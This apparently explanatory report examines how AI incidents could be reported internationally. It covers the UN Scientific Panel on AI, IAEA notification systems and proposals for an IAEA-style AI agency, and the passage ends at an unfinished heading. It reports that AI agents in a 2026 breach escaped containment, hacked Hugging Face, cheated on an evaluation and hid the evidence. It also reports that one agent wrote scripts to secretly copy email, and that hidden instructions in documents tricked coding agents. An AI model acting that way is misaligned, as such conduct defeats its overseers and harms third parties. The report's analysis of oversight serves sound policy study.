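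Member states do not have to wait for the review, because any of them can propose a resolution at a formal meeting. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American objection that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". A resolution to have a UN office receive voluntary reports may well win a similar majority. It would have to name the office, state who may submit reports and who may read them, and provide money beyond existing resources. It still could not oblige the United States, where OpenAI and several other frontier developers are based, to send any reports.

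A Secretary-General could also start a smaller effort without a new resolution, by inviting developers to send accounts of serious incidents to an existing UN office. Guterres has made similar appeals, addressing his child safety pledge directly to companies and asking them to publish the environmental footprint of their systems. Companies could ignore the invitation, and the office would have no extra staff. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision would fall to his successor.

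## Can the UN Scientific Panel use incident data?

The Panel can use any incident data that others have made public, and has done so once, but it cannot obtain data that a developer or government withholds. It therefore depends on published investigations, databases and company statements, which are sparse and uneven for AI incidents.

### What "existing research" covers

The General Assembly did not define "existing research", and the Panel has interpreted it broadly. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach drew on company disclosures as well as academic work. Under this interpretation, members may also use court filings, regulators' annual statistics and public incident databases. They can compare cases, point out where accounts conflict and tell governments what evidence is missing.

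A developer does not have to hand over its logs or let its engineers answer questions. The resolution also has no procedure for receiving confidential reports, so an employee who sent one could not be sure who would read it. The Panel has a secretariat, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its role as "enabling", which means logistical, administrative and other support at the members' request.

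A clear advantage of the arrangement is that the Panel's findings do not need UN review or approval, so a government that dislikes a brief about one of its companies cannot hold it back.

The members also restrict what they include. In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), co-chair Maria Ressa says the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding in its first report. This keeps the Panel from drawing broad conclusions from one event, but a strict consensus rule would tend to exclude early warnings, because a new kind of failure usually starts as a single case with little research behind it.

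### Incidents in the first annual report

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The members called it preliminary, and Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports that a more comprehensive one is expected in 2027.

In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treated incident reporting as one part of "continuous measurement" (tracking how a system behaves after release), alongside anonymised usage data from developers and outcomes that users report. It cited public incident databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the EU's coming requirement that providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents. The panel noted that expanding such databases would follow the practice of other high-consequence industries. It mentioned the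 databases as useful tools but did not use them there to show a trend.

Real incidents appear in the report mainly as individual cases. One is the suicide of a 14-year-old boy whose mother told the US Congress that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense fantasy before his death. Another is a set of automated phone calls that used a cloned voice of a head of state to urge people not to vote. Cases like these show that a harm can happen, and often how it happens, but not how common it is.

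The frequencies the report does give come from studies in which researchers knew the number of attempts. Attackers who hid instructions in documents tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts, and studies of chatbots in mental health found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. The Internet Watch Foundation's figure of more than 8,000 AI-generated child abuse images and videos in 2025 is instead a count, so it depends on how much material the foundation's analysts could examine as well as on how much existed.

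The Panel acknowledged its dependence on developers. It wrote that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", and that assurance of safety therefore rests largely on developers' goodwill. It also called for incident-reporting frameworks that take account of attribution (whose agent acted) and operational control (who was in charge of it), a problem Hugging Face faced within weeks.

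### The thematic brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July, so the brief came ten weeks after it ended, much too late to serve as a warning. The Panel could do little about most of the delay, because it had few details to analyse until OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their detailed reports in late August. The brief came 26 days after those reports, which is quick for a scientific assessment.

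The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that accompanies the brief, lists as its sources both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. From these the members concluded, as OpenAI had, that the breach was a case of misalignment. They explained that developers can often reduce ordinary errors by making a system more competent, but that a more competent misaligned system may only get better at pursuing the wrong goal. In a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes, the members wrote that the agents had "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence.

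The Panel also found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and the graver concern was that current training methods may lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might occur. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations. The Panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a direct argument for pooling incident reports.

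The Panel could not check much of this for itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026), which reposts METR's summary, describes two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but the Panel could not see the redacted material. The METR and Redwood review also covered only one week in July, so the Panel's account of events in May and June probably rests largely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

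An outside laboratory could not repeat the test either. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the intrusion primarily to a "highly capable, internal-only research model", which other researchers cannot run.

These gaps matter because experts disagree about the cause. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system worked as OpenAI had built it. They write that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They blame the company's security engineering and incentives, and would rely more on legal liability than on technical fixes. They also object to the Panel's use of the agents' messages as evidence of motive, as when it wrote that some agents "willingly" gave up their own reward for the benefit of the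 group.

The first criticism is partly unfair, because the Panel said that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and discussed civil liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and defining reasonable care. The second criticism is stronger, because a message about sacrifice is good evidence of what a model wrote, and the pattern of actions around it is good evidence of coordination, but neither establishes a motive in the human sense. The Panel included a disclaimer saying this, but Tucker and colleagues think it did not follow the disclaimer consistently.

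More data could help settle the dispute over what caused the misconduct. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. If impossible tasks and weak controls were the main cause, most of the misconduct should disappear when agents get solvable tasks in a well-secured environment. If training was the main cause, agents should keep looking for shortcuts even then. Testing this would require records of many comparable runs, including those without incidents, and OpenAI holds those records.

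Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel chose this incident over all others. The Panel probably chose it because it had the fullest public record. A panel that can use only published material will tend to study the incidents that companies have documented best, and these may not be the most dangerous.

### How the climate panel gets its data

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, works under a similar limit. Its authors assess published literature, while national weather services, space agencies and research institutes run the weather stations, satellites and ocean buoys. The WMO helps these organisations coordinate their networks and exchange the results. By the time IPCC authors start an assessment, other scientists have analysed the measurements in thousands of papers,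 so the IPCC loses little by having no power to demand data.

The UN has set up a body to assess AI but no observing network to supply it with data. Developers hold most of the relevant records, and no public agency collects them worldwide on a regular schedule. Incident databases contain only the incidents that someone noticed and made public. They have no equivalent of a weather station's readings on ordinary days, which let scientists work out how unusual a heatwave is.

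The AI Panel has some advantages over the IPCC. A full IPCC assessment takes several years, and governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel produced its brief in ten weeks without asking governments to approve the wording.

The IPCC's task force on greenhouse gas inventories is a useful model for incident reporting. It writes the methods that governments use to estimate their emissions, and governments send the estimates to the secretariat of the UN climate convention. The AI Panel could similarly work out how to count incidents and the amount of AI use behind them without receiving any reports itself. Because the General Assembly wants the Panel's work to be non-prescriptive, the Panel would have to offer the method as an option, which would take effect only if governments adopted it.

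### Why incident counts are not rates

Public databases are currently the main source of worldwide incident data, but it is hard to count incidents from them. The OECD's monitor, for example, has two entries on the same breach: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July. The monitor labels both summaries as AI-generated. The first names one of the models and states that the intruders stole no customer data, while the second gives the dates of the attack and mentions the FBI. Someone counting entries would count this breach twice. They could also undercount, since a single entry about OpenAI's notices to dozens of third parties in September could cover dozens of separate events.

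News coverage is also selective, because journalists are more likely to write about well-known companies and dramatic failures, and they cannot report incidents they never hear about. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". If an error like that injured a patient in a rural clinic, the case might never reach a news outlet that the monitor follows.

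A company's disclosure policy can also change the count. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in the same week that it announced a new system for disclosing such incidents. Six new database entries would reflect the decision to disclose, not worse behaviour by its agents that week. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The event was a few weeks old by then, so a database sorted by disclosure date would put it in the wrong month. Outsiders would probably never have discovered this near miss if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

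Even a complete and accurate count of incidents has to be divided by a measure of exposure to give a rate. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Aviation authorities, for example, divide accidents by flights or flight hours. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the number of users, conversations or tasks, but the Panel noted in July that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms.

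The number of entries in a database is the product of four quantities:

*entries = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents made public × entries per public incident*

A rise in entries can come from any of the four factors. Suppose people give AI agents 10 billion tasks in one year, and 500 of them end in an incident. The press reports 20% of these incidents, and each reported incident gets one entry, so the database has 100 entries. The next year it has 200. The table shows three situations that would each produce this doubling.

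| | Tasks | Share made public | Entries | Actual incidents | Incidents per billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10 billion | 20% | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Year two, use grows fivefold | 50 billion | 20% | 200 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Year two, use grows fivefold and reporting improves | 50 billion | 40% | 200 | 500 | 10 |
| Year two, use grows by half and reporting gets worse | 15 billion | 10% | 200 | 2,000 | 133 |

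In the first version of year two, the rate falls by 60% while the number of entries doubles. In the last, the rate rises to more than two and a half times its earlier level. A minister who saw only the 200 entries could not tell whether the rate had fallen or risen.

The number of incidents can rise even when the rate falls. In the first version it doubles from 500 to 1,000, which matters more to hospitals and police forces than the rate per task. The rate per task can also mislead because tasks may get longer. The Panel's July report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. A task in year two may therefore involve many more steps than a task in year one, with more chances for something to go wrong. Customer use is the wrong measure for incidents during internal testing, and the number of test runs would be a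 better one.

Very serious incidents are also so rare that chance strongly affects the yearly count. If the true average stayed at 1.5 a year, about 44% of years would still have two or more, so a rise from one incident to two is weak evidence of a trend. Near misses are more frequent, so a change would be detectable sooner, but public databases are least likely to contain them.

### A data feed the Panel could use

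The Panel needs a list of distinct cases and a measure of exposure, neither of which public databases provide. National authorities in places that already require reports could supply the list. Each case would need an identifier, so that two countries reporting the same event do not count it twice, and separate dates for the event and its disclosure. The Panel would seldom need the developer's name to look for patterns.

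Developers would have to supply the exposure data, and they may regard exact usage figures as commercial secrets, but broad ranges would often be enough. For example, developers might tell a statistical office only that agents handled 5 to 15 billion tasks in the first year and 40 to 60 billion in the second. If there were 100 public incidents in the first year and 200 in the second, the rate would be 6.7 to 20 per billion tasks in the first year and 3.3 to 5 in the second. The Panel could conclude that the rate had fallen without knowing any company's figures.

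The Panel would still need to know whether the share of incidents that become public had changed. Ecologists and epidemiologists estimate this kind of share by using the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate the total. If an authority's confidential list had 60 incidents, the press had reported 100, and 12 appeared on both, the estimated total would be 60 × 100 ÷ 12, or 500. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Serious incidents probably appear on both more often, which would make the estimate too low. A low estimate would still be more useful than none, and the authority could match the lists itself and publish only the two totals and the overlap.

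To study causes, the Panel would need access to the case files. A workable arrangement would leave the files with the authority or the developer and let a few Panel members read them there under written terms. The developer could ask the members to leave trade secrets and unfixed security flaws out of what they publish, but could not change their conclusions. The members would publish a list of what they left out. METR's work at OpenAI shows that a similar short visit is possible. Members with ties to an AI company could not work on cases involving that company or its competitors.

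The Panel could probably use incident statistics without a new UN resolution. If national authorities or the OECD published them with a description of the method, the Panel could analyse them as existing research. Reading confidential files is harder to fit within the Panel's mandate, and companies would want firm secrecy rules before agreeing to it, so it would probably need a decision by the General Assembly.

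## How does the IAEA collect incident reports?

Since 1980, nuclear regulators have exchanged the kind of case files that the AI Panel lacks. The IAEA collects incident reports through several systems, each with its own rules, and only one is based on a binding duty to report accidents. Proposals for an AI agency often cite the IAEA as if it had a single system.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to warn one another of accidents that could spread radiation across a border. States send these warnings through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) collects technical lessons from power plants. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the severity of events for the public, and the Incident and Trafficking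 Database (ITDB) tracks lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material. All five are separate from the IAEA's safeguards inspections.

| System | Legal basis | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who can read the reports | Members and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Treaty of 1986 | The state with authority over the facility | A release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | "Forthwith" | States at risk and the IAEA, which informs other governments | 136 parties; no separate count of notifications |
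| USIE | Practical arrangement that serves the Convention | Official contact points | A nuclear or radiological incident or emergency | The Convention's, where it applies | Officials whom states and international organisations designate | Over 150 states; 178 events reached the IAEA by all routes in 2024 |
| IRS | Voluntary | National representatives | An unusual event important for safety | None binding | Nuclear professionals in participating countries | 37 countries in 2022; 65 reports in 2024 |
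| INES | Voluntary | National authorities | Level 2 or above, or international public interest | "Promptly", but not binding | Anyone | Over 70 national officers in 2011; 24 events on the public list in November 2026 |
| ITDB | Voluntary | Participating states | Material outside regulatory control | None binding | Participating states and selected international organisations; the public gets summaries | 145 states; 236 reports in 2025 |

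### From Chernobyl to a treaty in six months

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. By then, governments downwind had lost two days in which they could have tested milk and told people what to avoid.

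Government experts drafted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in Vienna that July and August. According to the IAEA's cover note to the text, the agency's General Conference adopted it at a special session held from 24 to 26 September. Three states agreed to be bound on 26 September, which was enough to bring the Convention into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion.

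The low threshold of three states helps to explain the speed, but wide membership took much longer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status page, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, now lists 136 parties, including four international organisations and 31 countries with a nuclear power plant in operation, among them the United States, China and Russia. States are still joining. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan did so in 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register.

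### What the Convention requires, and what it leaves to governments

The full text is available in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under Article 1, the Convention applies when four conditions hold:

- the accident involves a listed nuclear facility or activity of a member state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control;
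- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to;
- the release has crossed an international border or may do so;
- the release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

The state must then "forthwith notify" the countries at risk and the IAEA of what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can notify the countries directly or through the agency. It must also promptly send information that would help them protect their people, such as the established or assumed cause, the amount released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. It only has to send the information it has at the time, but must update it as the emergency develops. The IAEA forwards the first notice to other governments and gives them the details on request. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

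The Convention does not define "forthwith" in hours or set a radiation level at which a release becomes significant, so much depends on the judgment of the government that has the accident. A government that considers a release too small to matter abroad can decide not to report it, and other states may have no evidence to the contrary. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1, but they do not have to.

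Accidents with nuclear weapons are the most important case under Article 3. The list of facilities in Article 1 includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which as worded would cover a military submarine's reactor, but the list does not mention weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have said they would voluntarily report weapons accidents as well.

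Enforcement is also weak. If two members disagree about what the Convention requires and cannot settle the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of this procedure when it joins, as Uzbekistan did. The Convention, as published by the Centre for International Law, contains no penalties for failing to report an accident and gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site.

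In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The IAEA asked governments about possible sources, and none reported an accident. Measurements suggested a source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied that a facility there was responsible. The concentrations elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the release may not have met the Convention's reporting threshold, and the source could remain officially unexplained without a clear breach of the treaty.

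### How the warnings travel

States send urgent notices through the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which keeps a list of contact points worldwide, according to the IAEA's *Emergency notification and reporting*. Their main channel is USIE, which replaced two older systems. The IAEA launched it in June 2011, during the response to the Fukushima Daiichi accident, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* (2011).

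Only officials designated by governments and international organisations can log in to USIE, and what they can read depends on their role. The IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication* reports more than 1,400 users from over 150 states and 19 international organisations. The site covers security incidents as well as accidents, which is more than the Convention requires.

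On 1 January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa prefecture in Japan. Energy Jobline reports that a USIE message reached the IAEA's emergency manager just over an hour later, warning that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. The plants reported no abnormalities, but Japan had sent the notice before anyone could be sure of that, and the unnecessary warning did little harm. To receive such messages at any hour, the centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby.

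The IAEA learns of incidents from national authorities, but also from earthquake alerts and the media. Its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* counts 178 events it learned of this way in 2024 that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities.

The IAEA regularly sends test messages to its emergency contact points, which the Convention requires states to keep available at all times. According to the same review, only 42% confirmed the test messages in 2024, down from 51% the year before. That is a poor result for a network that has existed for almost four decades, although a missed test does not prove that a country would miss a real alarm. The agency also runs larger exercises, including one hosted by Romania in June 2025 that included cybersecurity.

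### Learning from events at power plants

The IAEA and the NEA jointly manage the IRS for engineers and regulators who want to prevent future accidents. The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* explains that each country chooses who may submit reports and pass on what they learn from others. A report describes the event, analyses its cause, and sets out corrective actions and lessons. Preparing one takes time, so the IRS would be useless for warnings.

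Participation in the IRS is voluntary, though it has some support in treaty law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which had 96 parties at the end of 2024, calls on its members to collect and learn from operating experience. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* cites Article 19 of that treaty as part of the background to its guidance. Article 19 does not require members to file an IRS report on each unusual event by a set deadline.

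The public cannot read the reports. The IAEA's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience* limits their use to organisations that work in the industry, such as regulators, operators, vendors and research institutes. Engineers can still learn about a design fault at a similar plant abroad. The representatives also meet to discuss recent cases. The NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) describes a meeting near Paris in autumn 2025, where 35 participants from 23 countries, the European Commission and the IAEA heard more than 20 presentations on recent events.

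The annual number of reports has fallen. The NEA counted 342 between July 1996 and June 1999, or 114 a year, and 258 from 2012 to 2014, or 86 a year. PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system* gives a total of 246 from 2015 to 2017, or 82 a year. In 2024 the IAEA received 65, about one for every six of the world's 415 operating reactors.

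This could mean that plants have become safer, that countries have become more selective about what they report, or that they report fewer of the incidents they should. There is some evidence that countries put uneven effort into reporting. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, an undated textbook excerpt, notes that countries' contributions are often out of proportion to the number of plants they operate, and attributes this to local organisational problems.

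Two smaller systems work similarly. The Fuel Incident Notification and Analysis System covers sites such as fuel factories and had collected 312 reports by the end of 2024, roughly ten a year since its start in 1992. Its 41 member states have more than 92% of the world's fuel cycle facilities. The other system, for research reactors, dates from 1997 and had 62 participating countries in 2022.

### Rating events for the public

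INES, the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear and radiological events, is the part of the agency's work that the public is most likely to know, because news reports quote its levels. According to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009), experts convened by the IAEA and the NEA developed the scale in 1990 to communicate how serious an event was for safety. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The country where an event happens rates it. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* states that the scale is voluntary and is not a notification or reporting system for use in emergencies.

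Countries have nevertheless agreed on when to tell the IAEA about a rating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has committed to sending a rating for events at level 2 or above and for events that attract international public interest. The NRC rates events itself instead of requiring plant operators to use the scale, so operators need to follow only one set of domestic rules.

Ratings appear on a public website that the IAEA hosts, but national authorities write the entries and remain responsible for them. On 24 November 2026, the site listed 24 events. Six of the ten most recent were rated level 2, and the authorities had filed them between 35 and 284 days after the event. The longest delay was for a British case in which a worker had inhaled radioactive material. Routine health monitoring identified the case, so much of the delay may have come before anyone knew about it.

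The other four entries arrived within three days. Mexico reported a theft of medical isotopes, and Iran reported strikes on or near sites with nuclear or radioactive material and blamed them on Israel and the United States. Iran filed each of its three entries on the day of the strike, without a rating. Ten entries are too few to establish a pattern, but authorities may report faster when someone else is to blame. The Iranian entries also show that a state can use a shared website to publish its own account of a dispute.

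The scale drew heavy criticism after Fukushima. Japan's regulator gave the accident a provisional level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. Critics argued that the ratings lagged behind events and then alarmed people by equating the accident with Chernobyl, even though Japanese officials estimated that the release was about a tenth as large. *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a summary table from the Indian regulator AERB, lists both accidents at level 7, because the scale has no higher level to separate them.

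The IAEA's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which member states endorsed that September, called for a review of how countries used INES to communicate. The agency published further guidance, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, in October 2014. According to an IAEA leaflet, a country may issue a provisional rating while facts are missing, then a final one with an explanation of any difference. This practice addresses the confusion over changing ratings better than it addresses the ceiling at level 7. Some of the criticism also arose because people were using INES, a tool for public communication, as a live guide to an emergency.

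### Tracking lost and stolen material

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) dates from 1995, when governments were worried about nuclear smuggling. States use it to share information on radioactive material outside regulatory control, whether criminals have tried to sell it or a scrap dealer has found it by chance. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* says the database is used to exchange information about cases and to analyse them for patterns that may reveal a threat or vulnerability.

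The IAEA's database held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, and almost 55% of those happened during transport. No single country would have seen enough thefts to tell so clearly that transport was the weak point, and the IAEA could publish the finding without releasing the underlying files.

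Most members report nothing in a given year. According to NucNet, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents in 2025, compared with 147 incidents in 2024. The IAEA attributed the increase to late reports of earlier incidents. The totals support this explanation, since the IAEA's running total rose by exactly 236, from 4,390 a year earlier to 4,626. The annual figure therefore counts new reports, some of them about old incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 111 states had no incidents, missed them or chose not to report them. A short annual statement from each country that had found nothing would help to separate these cases.

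### Which features could carry over to AI?

Several of these systems work because governments license each nuclear site, so they know how many there are and who has to report. This lets the IAEA estimate what share of fuel cycle facilities its members have. The same is not true of AI, but governments could keep a similar register of the few companies that train frontier models and the places where they test them. They could not register everyone who runs a model after its developer has released it for download. Nuclear-style reporting therefore suits incidents during development and testing, like the Hugging Face breach, better than incidents among users.

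A reluctant government also has a reason to report a large radiation release, because foreign detectors will probably find it anyway. In 2024, 51 states routinely shared radiation measurements through the IAEA. An AI agent that breaks into a network also leaves traces, but these may not identify its owner, as Hugging Face found. An AI agency would depend more than the IAEA on developers and their employees to report incidents, and would be less likely to catch those who did not.

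The IAEA also depends on national regulators, because a state can report only what it knows. The Convention makes states responsible for reporting accidents at private companies, and nuclear operators must tell their regulator about accidents as a condition of their licence. California has a reporting mandate for AI, but it cannot join a treaty on its own. The US government would need its own legal right to receive developers' reports before it could reliably forward them.

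The severity scale would be the hardest system to copy. Nuclear experts can compare many events by the amount of radioactivity released or the dose people received. No comparable unit exists for a stolen credential, a power cut and a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager. An AI scale could use rougher criteria, such as how many countries an incident affected and whether the developer had regained control. Fukushima is still a reason to send warnings before debating the rating.

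The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) records thefts of radioactive material. Like that material, stolen model weights, the files that contain a trained model, can pass between criminals and across borders. But someone who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer, unlike the owner of a stolen radioactive source, may have no missing item to report.

An AI agreement could reuse the Convention's trigger with new wording, because the trigger does not require harm to have occurred. The AI version might apply when a model has escaped its developer's control, or is likely to, and could affect important systems in another country. OpenAI's May episode might have met that test, since models were already reaching the open internet. Governments would still argue about what counts as "important", much as they can argue about radiological significance. The rule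 on what a notice must contain needs little change, since a first notice under the Convention does not have to give the cause.

Governments could also set up round-the-clock contact points for AI before agreeing on any treaty. The IAEA's test results suggest that someone will have to test these contacts often and follow up with those that don't answer. The split between USIE and the IRS is a working model for the separate channels an AI body would probably need.

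The IAEA's practice of following up news and earthquake alerts may be even more useful for AI, because victims of an AI incident may notice it before the developer does and may live in a country that has not joined the AI body. The body could open a file based on a victim's public statement and ask the likely host state to confirm it. In July 2026, it could have started asking questions five days before OpenAI came forward, though it would not yet have known which developer was involved.

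## Who has called for an IAEA-style agency for AI, and would it receive incident reports?

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's inspectors rather than its incident reporting systems. OpenAI's leaders and the UN Secretary-General made the comparison in 2023, but neither proposed that the new body receive accident reports. Incident reporting became a common demand only after the Hugging Face breach, and most of the 2026 proposals that include it would make it voluntary or do not name a recipient. The clearest exception is an October 2026 letter in which about 400 scientists call for an international registry.

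### Calls for inspectors, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a blog post that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy the most powerful models. Its inspectors might find evidence of an accident during an audit, but developers would have no duty to report it. The next month, Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and added that only member states could create it.

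In October 2023, just before the first global summit on AI safety, a group of experts proposed an AI treaty. According to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), it would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, fund joint safety research, and create a "compliance commission" that, like the IAEA, would check that states kept to the treaty. An accident with a model trained below the cap would not breach that limit, so the commission might never hear of it. Several signatories also sat on the UN Advisory Body, which decided the following year not to recommend an agency.

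In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but it does not appear to have given WAICO a role in receiving incident reports. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, mention WAICO among China's initiatives but argue for a global safety system centred on the UN. They cite, as part of their case, a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These are raw counts from the OECD's news-based monitor, so the roughly twentyfold rise does not show an equal rise in the danger from AI.

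By September 2025, Guterres was promoting other institutions. In his speech at the launch of the Global Dialogue, published as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, he based the UN's work on policy, science and capacity-building. He called the Scientific Panel "the world's early warning system", although governments had not given it the power to receive warnings. The same week, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted the agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left governments to decide what the red lines should be.

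### Finland and Norway's call for an institution

The idea of an agency returned to the UN after the July 2026 breach. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with other leaders. Its text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
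- Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards and more transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents".
- UN member states should "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The leaders requested incident reporting and the new institution separately, so they did not ask for the institution to receive the reports. "Shared reporting" could mean a joint database, a common form, or an occasional exchange between regulators. The leaders also made no requests of companies about incidents, although a developer is often the first to know that something has gone wrong.

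Another problem is that the institution would convene states when a model passes a capability threshold, whether or not the model has caused an accident. A less capable model could cause a serious accident without triggering a meeting. If the institution had existed in July, the Hugging Face breach would have led to a meeting only if someone had argued that it showed a dangerous level of capability.

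The statement does not mention the IAEA, but Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre made the comparison himself. Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would prefer an IAEA-like body within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays the interview, reports that Støre hoped the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would also take up the idea. This flexibility may attract more governments, but the choice of body matters a lot for incident reporting, because the IAEA has permanent staff who can answer a warning at night, while the G7 and G20 have no permanent secretariat.

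The statement has 22 signatures, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some press accounts incorrectly refer to 22 countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the statement and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The statement is not binding, so even the signatories have no duty to share incident reports.

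A former chief of staff at the OECD, writing in IPS Journal, would add mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism to the proposal. She would decide what the body has to do before arguing about where it belongs. She notes that governments set up the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s and created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. A risk registry would list dangers identified in advance, so it would complement an incident registry but could not replace one.

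She also raises a practical problem that the leaders did not address. The Basel Committee of banking supervisors works because its members have roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she writes that those that exist cannot investigate or penalise companies. An incident report sent to such a group would reach officials with very different powers to act on it.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

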